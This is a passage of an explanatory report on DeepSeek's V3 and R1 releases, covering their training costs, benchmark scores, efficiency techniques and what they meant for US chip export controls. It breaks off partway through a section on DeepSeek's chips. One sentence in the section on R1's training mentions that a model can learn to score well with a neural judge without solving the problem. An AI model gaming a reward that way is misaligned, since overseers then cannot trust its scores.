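# The DeepSeek releases of 2024–2025 as a test of US strategic assumptions

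## What did DeepSeek release, and what had Washington assumed?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. Liang Wenfeng, who runs a hedge fund, founded it in July 2023. It builds large language models, which are programs trained on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) to write text one token at a time. The company released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1, a model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Both came close to the leading American systems on standard tests. DeepSeek sold access to them at a small fraction of American prices, and it put the computing cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. The United States had spent more than two years restricting China's supply of advanced AI chips, hoping to prevent Chinese companies from building models this capable. The two releases started a long argument in Washington about which part of that strategy,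 if any, had been wrong.

DeepSeek's money and first chips came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang cofounded in 2015 and that trades using machine learning. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), traces much of DeepSeek's skill to this parentage. High-frequency trading firms compete over nanoseconds, so they employ engineers solely to get more speed out of the same hardware. Liang told an interviewer that High-Flyer had gone from one graphics chip to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022 it owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100, then the world's most advanced AI chip, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, held as many. DeepSeek therefore started in 2023 with the backing of an established company,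 which had bought its A100s before the first American chip rule existed.

### The releases in order

- May 2024: V2, an open-weight model with 236 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It proved two money-saving design features that V3 kept.
- 20 November 2024: R1-Lite-Preview, a free trial version on DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek (2024) claimed the level of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on two sets of mathematics problems.
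- 26 December 2024: V3, with a technical report and downloadable weights.
- 20 January 2025: R1, on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, together with six smaller models trained on its outputs.
- 27 January 2025: Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day. By then DeepSeek's app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.
- 25 March 2025: V3-0324, an update of V3.
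- 28 May 2025: R1-0528, an update of R1.
- 21 August 2025: V3.1, a single model that answers either directly or after written reasoning.
- 22 September 2025: V3.1-Terminus, a minor update that fixed language errors.
- 29 September 2025: V3.2-Exp, an experimental version with a cheaper way of handling long texts.
- 1 December 2025: V3.2, the finished version.

The next release on DeepSeek's public list is a preview of V4 in April 2026. When the market fell, V3 and its cost figure had been public for a month, and a preview of R1 had been free to try for two months.

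### What the two models are

Compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, can be measured in chip-hours or in arithmetic operations (FLOP). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, or a little under two months. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, because the network consists of many small "experts" and a router picks a few for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The figure would be about eighteen times as large if V3 used every parameter on every token.

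Both models are open-weight, meaning that DeepSeek published the trained parameters. Anyone with the hardware can run them, and no one can withdraw them. The hardware requirement is substantial, since each model takes up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. R1 carries the very permissive MIT licence, and DeepSeek (2025) expressly invited users to commercialise the model and train other models on its outputs. The company did not publish its training data.

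R1 is also a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) paper describes how the company got there, starting with an experimental version named R1-Zero. The trainers gave the model problems with checkable answers, in mathematics and programming for instance, and had it produce 16 attempts at each. A simple program, with no human judge, gave each attempt a reward *r* for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning in the right place. The training procedure then compared each attempt with its 15 siblings:

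A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training made attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. DeepSeek gave R1-Zero no examples of good reasoning. Over the run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its answers grew steadily longer. The answers were also hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with a few thousand example conversations, then repeated R1-Zero's reinforcement stage, trained the result on a wider range of material and finished with a second round of reinforcement.

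### Scores and prices

DeepSeek compared its models with American ones, including OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, its Anthropic counterpart Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The table gives scores from *DeepSeek-R1*, in percent except for the Codeforces rating.

| Test | GPT-4o (May 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct. 2024) | V3 | o1 (Dec. 2024) | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
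| MMLU (general knowledge) | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science) | 49.9 | 65.0 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 16.0 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (contest programming, rating) | 759 | 717 | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
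| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 16.0 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |

V3 looks strongest in mathematics, though the comparison slightly favors it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* attributes much of the margin to training data generated by an internal version of R1, so V3 was a general-purpose model that had learned some of a reasoning model's methods. V3 trailed Claude on science questions and software repair, and it trailed both American models on factual questions. R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming but trailed it on science, code editing and especially factual recall, where the gap was 17 points. Neither R1 nor o1 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet at repairing real software.

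DeepSeek ran these tests itself but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because it found OpenAI's service hard to reach from mainland China. AIME 2024 has thirty problems, so R1's lead of 0.6 points is less than a fifth of one problem. DeepSeek also concedes that its filters could not catch paraphrased test questions in the training data, and that the older tests may have leaked as a result. Outside assessments also placed R1 close to o1. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers, R1 shared first place with o1 and an experimental Google model on 24 January 2025, after a correction for writing style. The research institute Epoch AI put R1 on a par with o1 on benchmarks in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*. R1 seems to have been uneven, but close to the best models then on public sale. OpenAI had already shown results from o1's successor, o3, on 20 December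 2024.

The prices were less ambiguous. Developers pay per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input. V3 launched at a promotional $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek-V3 ends promotional pricing, updates API service rates* (2025). DeepSeek's launch notice (2024) set the regular rates, from February, at $0.27 and $1.10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $3 and $15 at the time, the programmer Simon Willison noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* when V3 appeared, calling it a "dramatic new twist" if the quality held up. Claude was therefore 11 times as expensive as V3 at its regular rates on input and nearly 14 times on output. R1 went on sale at $0.55 and $2.19, while o1 cost $15 and $60, about 27 times as much on both, according to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. These ratios alone don't show how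 the companies' costs compare, because a company can sell below cost to win customers or far above it when it has no rival.

### The chip rules up to January 2025

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China and barred sales of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Government sources told CSIS that officials expected this to leave Chinese buyers with Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. Instead, Nvidia lowered the interconnect speed of its newer chips and kept selling them to China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800. A revision in October 2023 barred both chips, and Nvidia then designed the weaker H20 to fit the new limits. In December 2024, to keep China from making the chips it could no longer buy, the department restricted high-bandwidth memory, which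 AI chips depend on, and more kinds of chipmaking equipment. It also added 140 entities to its trade blacklist. The last rule, the "AI diffusion rule" of 13 January 2025, came out a week before R1. It extended licensing to most of the world, to stop chips reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centres in American and allied hands. It placed some 150 countries in a middle tier with limited access, as Yasir Atalan noted in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, and set the first export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models.

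### Five assumptions

The chip rules, and the confidence around them, made sense only if the following assumptions were true. Nobody in Washington adopted these assumptions as a list.

1. Frontier performance needs very large compute.
2. The controls deny China that compute.
3. The American lead is long.
4. The key methods stay inside American companies.
5. Spending protects the leaders.

The first assumption was implicit in the rules, since restricting chips achieves little unless AI capability depends on them, and engineers stated it explicitly. When V3 came out in December 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a comment that Willison reproduced that this level of capability was "supposed to require" clusters of about 16,000 chips, and that companies were by then building clusters of around 100,000. V3 had used 2,048. Karpathy compared it with Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's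 largest open model, which took 30.8 million chip-hours, eleven times V3's total, and looked weaker. The assumption can mean that a company needs enormous compute to be the first to reach a new level of capability, or to reach that level at all. People in the field never found the second version plausible. CSIS describes a familiar pattern in which a model needs a massive data centre one year and runs on a laptop or a single chip a few years later. A strategy can survive V3 if it depends on the first version, but not if it depends on the second.

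Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the official responsible for the controls, made a statement that bears on the second assumption. She said in December 2023 that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around the limits so that China could do AI with it, she would control that chip the very next day. Former officials told CSIS that people inside the government understood by December 2022, two months after the first rule, that sales of the A800 and H800 were defeating its purpose, but the government did not correct the rule until October 2023. So the architects of the controls assumed that the revised rule would deny China the compute, not that the original had done so during the year when those sales were legal. Much of the public debate in January 2025 missed this and treated V3 as news about the controls, although people inside the government had understood part of it two years earlier.

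Officials endorsed the third assumption mostly as an aim. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. He did not estimate how far ahead American AI models were, but private observers did. In *DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview was announced today. It's available via chatbot* (November 2024), a contributor to the forum LessWrong wrote that they had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind and now did not know what to think. That is one person's impression, but it fits CSIS's judgement that the technical advance was on trend and that the surprise was that it came from a Chinese laboratory. According to the dates in DeepSeek's own table, R1 appeared about five weeks after the version of o1 it matched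 in mathematics.

The fourth assumption, that secrecy would keep methods from rivals, was implicit and showed more in what people did than in what they said. The Decoder's *First open source alternative to OpenAI's o1 comes from China* reported that OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1-preview's reasoning, whereas DeepSeek's preview displayed its reasoning in full. *Reasoning Revealed*, a newsletter item on the preview, noted the same contrast. Washington's nearest equivalent was the diffusion rule's control on closed model weights, which treats a finished model as something a company can lock up. A method is harder to protect, because another good team working on the same problem can find it without any leak. According to CSIS, some of DeepSeek's techniques were new, while others were rediscoveries of techniques that American firms had already found and kept quiet.

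Executives and investors held the fifth assumption more than government did. In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience in India that it was hopeless for a small team with $10 million to compete with his company at training foundation models, though he added that they should try anyway. In his CSIS commentary, Atalan calls it conventional wisdom that the United States held a decisive advantage partly because its firms could afford massive compute budgets. He was writing after R1, and people tend to overstate how firm a consensus was once something has shaken it. The fall in Nvidia's shares on 27 January is some evidence that investors did hold a version of this belief.

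US officials had stated the second assumption publicly and the third as a goal, but had left the others unspoken, so it was easy to disagree afterwards about what the releases had disproved. It was easier still because V3, a near-frontier model from a Chinese company, contradicts the first two assumptions only when they are taken together. If such a model needs very large compute, and China cannot get very large compute, V3 should not exist. Its release does not show which of the two assumptions was false, or whether DeepSeek got round both by borrowing from American models.

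There are four main readings of the gap between what DeepSeek released and what Washington had assumed. Most of them already appeared in *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025), a collection of first reactions from Council on Foreign Relations experts that Michael Froman, the council's president, put together on 31 January 2025. The failure reading is that export controls failed because Chinese developers either obtained the chips anyway or learned to manage without the best ones. The necessity reading is that controls are needed, because DeepSeek relied on chips it got through early gaps in the controls or from covert suppliers, and a shortage will hurt more as models need more compute. The efficiency reading is that AI became cheaper for everyone to build, so chip limits and large budgets give less advantage than they used to. The distillation reading is that DeepSeek copied American models by training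 its own on their outputs, which saved it much of the work of discovery.

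## What did the models cost, and how much of the saving was new?

The view that the releases showed a gain in efficiency rests mostly on the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training V3. This final-run cost covers only the computing time for the training run that produced the released model. It leaves out earlier research, failed runs, staff and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek disclosed these omissions, but much of the confusion in January 2025 came from people comparing the figure with American companies' total budgets.

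### The published figures

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides the run into three stages and multiplies the chip-hours by a rental price of $2.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (example conversations and reinforcement) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
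| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 hourly rate is an assumption. DeepSeek describes the cluster as its own, so it probably never paid that rate, and at $3 an hour the total would be $8.4 million. The report also excludes "the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one ingredient to see how much it contributed.) The tiny post-training line is a little misleading too, because the table has no line for building the internal version of R1 that generated some of V3's training data. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article in an AI research newsletter, made much the same point soon after the release.

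DeepSeek published no cost for R1 until September 2025, when the journal *Nature* printed a peer-reviewed version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper with a long supplement. Training R1-Zero, the experimental version, took 512 H800s about 198 hours, or 101,000 chip-hours. Creating the example answers for a later stage took another 5,000, and R1 itself took 41,000. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. This covers only the reasoning stage and comes on top of the cost of V3, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted. The final runs for the two models together cost about $5.9 million. The $294,000 also leaves out trials on a smaller model of 30 billion parameters, which DeepSeek ran on its older A100s before committing to the large one.

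The $294,000 covered only further training of an existing model, which some coverage overlooked. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* said the figure appeared to have "completely shot down" a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that building a new model could eventually cost $100 billion or more. But Amodei was forecasting the full cost of building future models.

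The supplement did help with an older dispute over R1's compute. In January 2025, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that DeepSeek had kept quiet about the amount because it would show that the company had more chips than it admitted. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the same week, Amodei guessed that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". According to the supplement, R1 took about 5 percent of the compute used for V3. That figure, which only DeepSeek can confirm, fits Amodei's guess much better.

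### Is the V3 figure believable?

Nobody outside DeepSeek can audit the chip-hours, but anyone can check whether they are physically plausible. V3's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. Spread over the 2.664 million hours of main training, this gives

3.3 × 10²⁴ / (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁴

or about 340 trillion operations per second from each chip. Nvidia rates the H100 at roughly 990 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, and the H800 has the same computing power, as Patel and colleagues point out. DeepSeek's chips therefore ran at about 17 percent of their 8-bit peak, or 35 percent of their 16-bit peak. Real training always falls well short of the peak, and these are unremarkable numbers. DeepSeek would have had to claim several times fewer hours before the arithmetic gave it away.

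Amodei noted in a footnote that this check has a gap. Outsiders can verify the model's size because the weights are public, but they have to take DeepSeek's word for the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens as it reported, the run would have cost about $11 million, which would be embarrassing but would hardly change the argument.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the best comparison because Meta also published its total chip-hours. Llama took 30.8 million hours on H100s, eleven times as many chip-hours as V3. At $2 an hour, that comes to $61.6 million. Llama is a dense model that uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, 10.9 times the 37 billion that V3 uses. Meta trained on a similar amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens, so the difference in operations accounts for nearly all of the difference in hours. DeepSeek's chips seem to have done about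 as much arithmetic per hour as Meta's.

### What DeepSeek spent altogether

The final run was a small part of what DeepSeek needed to make V3. Interconnects estimated that the earlier experiments probably used two to four times as much compute as the published total, or $11 million to $22 million at the same price per unit of compute. The same article counted 139 technical authors on the V3 report and estimated that running the company for a year cost closer to $500 million, with wide error bars.

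Patel and colleagues went furthest, saying they were "confident" that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in AI chips. They estimated total spending of about $1.6 billion on servers and another $944 million on operating them. They compared presenting the $6 million as the cost of V3 to taking one part from a product's bill of materials and calling it the cost of the whole product.

These are outsiders' estimates, based on the belief that DeepSeek had access to a mix of about 50,000 Nvidia chips from the H100's generation. OODA Loop's summary of the same analysis gives $1.3 billion for the servers, not $1.6 billion. Amodei, who took the 50,000 figure from press reports and said he could not be certain of it, priced the chips at around $1 billion. DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used them for trading. The last spending Liang's companies had made public was $180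 million on two data centres by 2022. If $1.6 billion is right, High-Flyer financed nearly nine times that amount at a time when, according to Patel and colleagues, outside investors had little interest. This is a reason to treat the $1.6 billion figure with some care, though it isn't impossible.

Even the lowest of these estimates is about ninety times the final-run cost, but they are consistent with it because they measure total spending. A fair comparison with American companies must use the same measure for both. Amodei disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model V3 came closest to in general use, cost "a few $10M's" to train, but he would not give an exact number. DeepSeek therefore spent $5.6 million on its final run, compared with tens of millions for an American company. DeepSeek's total spending was estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars or more, while American companies had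 raised billions.

### How the savings arose

The largest saving came from the mixture of experts, a design that lets V3 use only a small part of its parameters on each token. V3 has 61 layers, and all but the first three contain 256 specialised sub-networks plus one that handles every token. For each token, a router scores the 256 and picks the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

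The difficulty is that routers tend to develop favourites. The chips that hold the popular experts fall behind, the other chips wait, and the neglected experts learn little. Engineers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek's answer was to give each expert a score *s* for its fit with the token and an adjustment *b* that counts only in the choice:

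- choose the eight experts with the highest *s* + *b*
- weight their outputs by *s* alone

After every training step, the software lowers *b* by 0.001 for each overloaded expert and raises it by 0.001 for each underloaded one. This spreads the work evenly, and *b* is never used directly to compute the model's answer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes keeping a very small penalty to guard against extreme imbalance within a single text.

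Compressed attention memory, which DeepSeek calls multi-head latent attention (MLA), saves money mainly when people use the model. To write a new token, a language model looks back at all the earlier ones, and it keeps a record of each to avoid computing it again. With V3's dimensions, an ordinary design would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer: 128 attention heads, each with 128 numbers for finding a relevant token and 128 for its content. MLA stores a summary of 512 numbers, from which the model reconstructs the rest, and 64 more for the token's position. The total is 576 numbers, a reduction of 98 percent. Patel and colleagues give 93 percent, probably because they compare MLA with a design that already saved some memory. Smaller records reduce the hardware a company needs to answer each request, so MLA does more to explain DeepSeek's low prices than to explain its $5.6 million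 training figure. It probably also made R1 cheaper to train, because that training consisted largely of generating very long answers.

Eight-bit arithmetic represents most numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, which in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations and also saves memory. But 8 bits can express very few distinct values, so one unusually large number in a batch forces a coarse scale on all the others. DeepSeek therefore gave each group of 128 numbers its own scale. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits when adding up long columns of results, which produced errors of up to nearly 2 percent in one test, so it moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 additions. It left the most sensitive components in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the 8-bit version's training error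 stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit version's. The real gain is less than twofold because part of the work stays in higher precision, as Interconnects notes.

DeepSeek overlapped communication with calculation to reduce delays that the American chip rules had made worse by slowing the links between H800 chips. V3's experts are spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so every token's data has to travel to its experts and back. DeepSeek found that, without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as long communicating as calculating. Its scheduling program, DualPipe, works on two batches at once, so that each chip calculates for one while the other's data is in transit. DeepSeek also limited each token to four servers and reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. The scheduling helps explain the comparison with Llama. Together with 8-bit arithmetic,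 it probably did not let DeepSeek get more out of each chip-hour than Meta did, but it kept a sparse model on restricted chips from getting much less.

DeepSeek also borrowed the idea of training V3 to predict one additional token beyond the next, which draws more information from the same text.

R1's saving came from how DeepSeek trained it to reason. Companies had often trained a second neural network to judge a model's answers. DeepSeek avoided such judges for mathematics, programming and logic, because a model can learn to score well with the judge without solving the problem, and because retraining the judge takes compute. It checked R1's answers with a simple program that costs almost nothing to run. DeepSeek also compared the attempts at each problem with one another, so it didn't need the network that the older method used to predict how well an attempt would score. R1-Zero produced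 512 answers in each of 10,400 training steps, or 5.3 million altogether. That part of the work cost $202,000, or just under four cents per answer.

How much of this could Washington, or anyone else, have read about before December 2024?

| Method | What it saves | Already in V2 (May 2024)? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Operations per token | Yes |
| Compressed attention memory (MLA) | Memory when answering | Yes |
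| Balancing by adjusted scores | Quality lost to the penalty | No |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Time and memory per operation | No |
| Overlap of communication and calculation | Waiting time | No, though V2 already limited how far tokens travel |
| Reinforcement with checked answers | Human examples and a second network | No; new with R1 |

The feature responsible for most of the elevenfold gap with Llama had thus been public for seven months. Patel and colleagues added that leading American laboratories had been training in 8 bits for some time. They still credited DeepSeek with innovations that those laboratories had not yet achieved, and expected Western companies to copy them almost immediately.

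### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei argued that it was not. Developers constantly find ways to get the same performance for less compute, and he guessed that these, together with better hardware, cut the cost of a given level of performance about fourfold a year. When he wrote, in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training lay 9 to 12 months back. In that time one would expect a model of equal quality to become three to four times cheaper. V3 was weaker than Claude, by a factor he put at about two: Anthropic could have matched V3 with half of Claude's training compute. As a formula, with *g* for the yearly gain, *t* for the years elapsed and *q* for the difference in quality:

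expected saving = g^t × q

With g = 4, t = 1 and q = 2, the result is 8, so V3 would have been on trend if it cost about an eighth as much as Claude. If "a few $10M's" for Claude means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost between a quarter and a ninth as much. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was on trend at best, and that what was new was that the first company to achieve the expected saving was Chinese.

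The value of *g* is open to doubt, and published estimates of it vary widely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 3 for better methods and 1.3 for cheaper hardware, which multiply to 3.9, almost exactly Amodei's figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 for methods alone. Amodei's earlier research group estimated 1.68 in 2020. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for individual models that matched earlier ones with less compute and found yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but it rates its method as quite unreliable. The table shows what each rate implies over the 7 to 10 months that Amodei put between the two models, rather than the full year behind his factor of 8.

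| Yearly gain (g) | Expected saving if V3 was half as good (q = 2) | Expected saving if V3 was equal (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 2.7–3.1 | 1.4–1.5 |
| 2 | 3.0–3.6 | 1.5–1.8 |
| 3 | 3.8–5.0 | 1.9–2.5 |
| 4 | 4.5–6.3 | 2.2–3.2 |
| 6 | 5.7–8.9 | 2.8–4.5 |
| 10 | 7.7–14 | 3.8–6.8 |

V3's saving against Claude was a factor of between 3.6 and 9. With *q* = 2, this fits any yearly rate from about 2 to 6, so Amodei's conclusion depends much less on his guess of 4 than on *q*. Someone who thinks V3 was Claude's equal (*q* = 1) and accepts a yearly gain of 3 would have to call V3 ahead of the trend. Amodei did not derive his factor of two, though he thought it generous to DeepSeek. Test scores don't settle the value of *q*, since V3 led in mathematics and trailed in science and software repair. A smaller objection is that his fourfold rate includes hardware progress, while V3 ran on chips of the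 H100's generation, which was not new. A rate of 3 is probably fairer.

A yearly average may also not describe any actual year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined a well-known estimate of 22,000-fold progress over a decade, or about 2.7-fold a year. Most of the gain its experiments could account for came from two changes, both years older than V3. Measured at 2023 compute levels and on a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer, the network design behind all current language models, supplied 72 percent of the gain. A better balance between model size and training data supplied most of the rest. Small models gained far less than large ones. If progress comes in a few large steps, being "on trend" is weaker evidence, for or against V3, than it seems. Estimates of efficiency progress also still disagree widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence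 Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which presents an economic model of whether AI could come to accelerate its own development, found that they differed by an order of magnitude, more than estimates of any other quantity the model needed.

Compared with Llama rather than Claude, V3 was far ahead of the trend. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the best open-weight model with a published compute budget, in July 2024, five months before V3. At a fourfold yearly gain, five months should bring a 1.8-fold saving. V3 needed an eleventh of Llama's chip-hours and was the better model, so the engineers who said in December that DeepSeek had made Meta look wasteful had a point. The two comparisons are compatible if Anthropic and perhaps a few others had already reached similar efficiency in private, while Meta had built a conventional dense model. That seems the most likely explanation, but it depends on Amodei's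 word, because Anthropic has published neither Claude's size nor its chip-hours.

People who saw a real break were often talking about something other than how fast costs were falling. In a reply to Amodei, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese engineer took DeepSeek as a sign that no country can now monopolise the technology. Interconnects called the engineering excellent, put the number of other laboratories that had done such things well at only three to five, and said DeepSeek had got much further than many experts predicted. Amodei could agree with all of these points. Even Patel and colleagues, who considered falling costs entirely normal, said DeepSeek was the first to reach this combination of cost and capability. They added that a further fivefold drop in costs by the end of 2025 should shock no one.

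The case for a break in cost is weaker for R1. According to the same analysis, Google had released a reasoning model, Gemini Flash 2.0 Thinking, a month earlier and at a lower price. Almost nobody outside the field noticed the release. Google's model beat R1 on the three benchmarks that Google had published, but three benchmarks are weak evidence for ranking the two models.

### What cheaper training means for compute and spending

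V3 contradicts the first assumption, that frontier performance needs very large compute, only if the assumption covers matching existing models as well as surpassing them. A company can match the previous year's models with a fraction of the compute they used. V3 gives no evidence that a company can be first to a new level of performance on a small budget, since by Amodei's reckoning it came close to American models that were seven to ten months older.

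The yearly rate of progress shows how long an advantage in compute should last. Suppose one company trains with *k* times as much compute as another. If the second company's compute stays fixed while methods improve by a factor *g* a year, it will match the first company's present level after

t = ln k / ln g

years. A tenfold advantage lasts 3.3 years if g is 2, 2.1 years if it is 3 and 1.7 years if it is 4. So efficiency gains put an expiry date on any given lead, and they were doing so before DeepSeek existed. For a policy that tries to keep rivals behind, this may be tolerable. It is a serious problem for a policy that tries to keep a particular capability out of someone's hands for good. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* draws the same consequence for treaties: monitors have to watch ever smaller quantities of compute, or start with a very wide net.

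Amodei's main objection to the efficiency reading was that developers spend their savings on better models. If a new method cuts the cost of training a model that solves 40 percent of a set of coding tasks from $10 million to $5 million, a company with $10 million will spend it all on a model that solves more than 40 percent. The long-run record supports him. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while methods also improved by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Once someone publishes a method, both sides can use it, and the side with more chips can use it on a larger scale. But this argument is about relative position, and it would not reassure anyone worried about what a model at V3's level could do.

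R1 looks like a more direct challenge, since it came close to matching o1 about four months after OpenAI announced o1, for less than $300,000 of additional computing. Amodei argued that reasoning training had only just begun, so raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million still brought enormous gains, and several companies could afford to compete. He expected this to end soon, as the leaders raised their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond. Patel and colleagues also expected the gaps to widen again. This forecast was reasonable in January 2025, but R1 by itself was not evidence for or against it.

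The fifth assumption, that spending protects the leaders, held up less well than the first. The version Sam Altman gave an audience in India survives, because DeepSeek was never a small team with $10 million. It had around 150 employees, thousands of advanced chips and, on every outside estimate, hundreds of millions of dollars. But by Interconnects' count the largest American companies were spending close to $10 billion a year or more on AI, and DeepSeek had come within a year of them with perhaps a twentieth of that. Interconnects also observed that once something is known to be possible, imitators can do it for about a tenth of the cost, because they don't pay for the dead ends. The leaders' spending gave them months as the only sellers of a given level of performance, before a rival offered something similar at a twenty-seventh of the price. Part of that price gap was probably OpenAI's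 profit margin rather than cheaper computing, since Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was selling access at cost to win customers.

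## Did the releases show that export controls had failed, or that they were needed?

The answer depends partly on which chips DeepSeek had and how it got them. The company has disclosed only a small part of its stock, and most other information about it comes from analysts with anonymous sources. About a year after R1, journalists and then a US official alleged that DeepSeek had started using chips that require a licence to ship to China.

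### DeepSeek's chips in January 2025

Nobody seriously disputes the A100s. High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 of them before the first chip rule of October 2022.

DeepSeek's claim that it used H800s is almost as secure. It reported using 2,048 of them for V3, and Nvidia could legally sell them to China until October 2023. DeepSeek did have a motive to lie. The H100 was never legal to sell in China, so, as CSIS points out, admitting to H100s would have meant admitting to illegal activity. But DeepSeek put a great deal of work into coping with slow links between chips, which would have been odd with a cluster of H100s. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, complained in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical help in using its H800s, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model,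 US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Moolenaar was attacking Nvidia, but his letter also supports DeepSeek's account of its hardware. None of this evidence shows that DeepSeek used only H800s.

Patel and colleagues, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had far more chips. The table gives their estimate, as CSIS reproduces it, with a rough conversion into H100s.

| Chip | Legal to sell to China? | Estimated number | Support | Training power in H100s |
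|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | 10,000 | Press reports; Liang's account of the build-up | 3,000 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 10,000 | DeepSeek's reports for 2,048; anonymous sources for the rest | 10,000 |
| H20 | Yes, in January 2025 | 30,000 | Anonymous sources | 4,500 |
| H100 | Never | 10,000 | Anonymous sources | 10,000 |

The conversion treats an H800 as equal to an H100 because the two have the same computing power. It counts an A100 as a little under a third of an H100, and divides the number of H20s by 6.7, the ratio of H100 to H20 computing performance given in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim. By this measure, the 50,000 newer chips that made headlines were equivalent to about 24,500 H100s for training. Amodei guessed that DeepSeek was within a factor of two or three of the major American companies in number of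 chips, but in computing power the factor is more like four to six. The conversion understates the H20's usefulness in one respect, since its fast memory suits it to generating long answers, which was most of the work in training R1.

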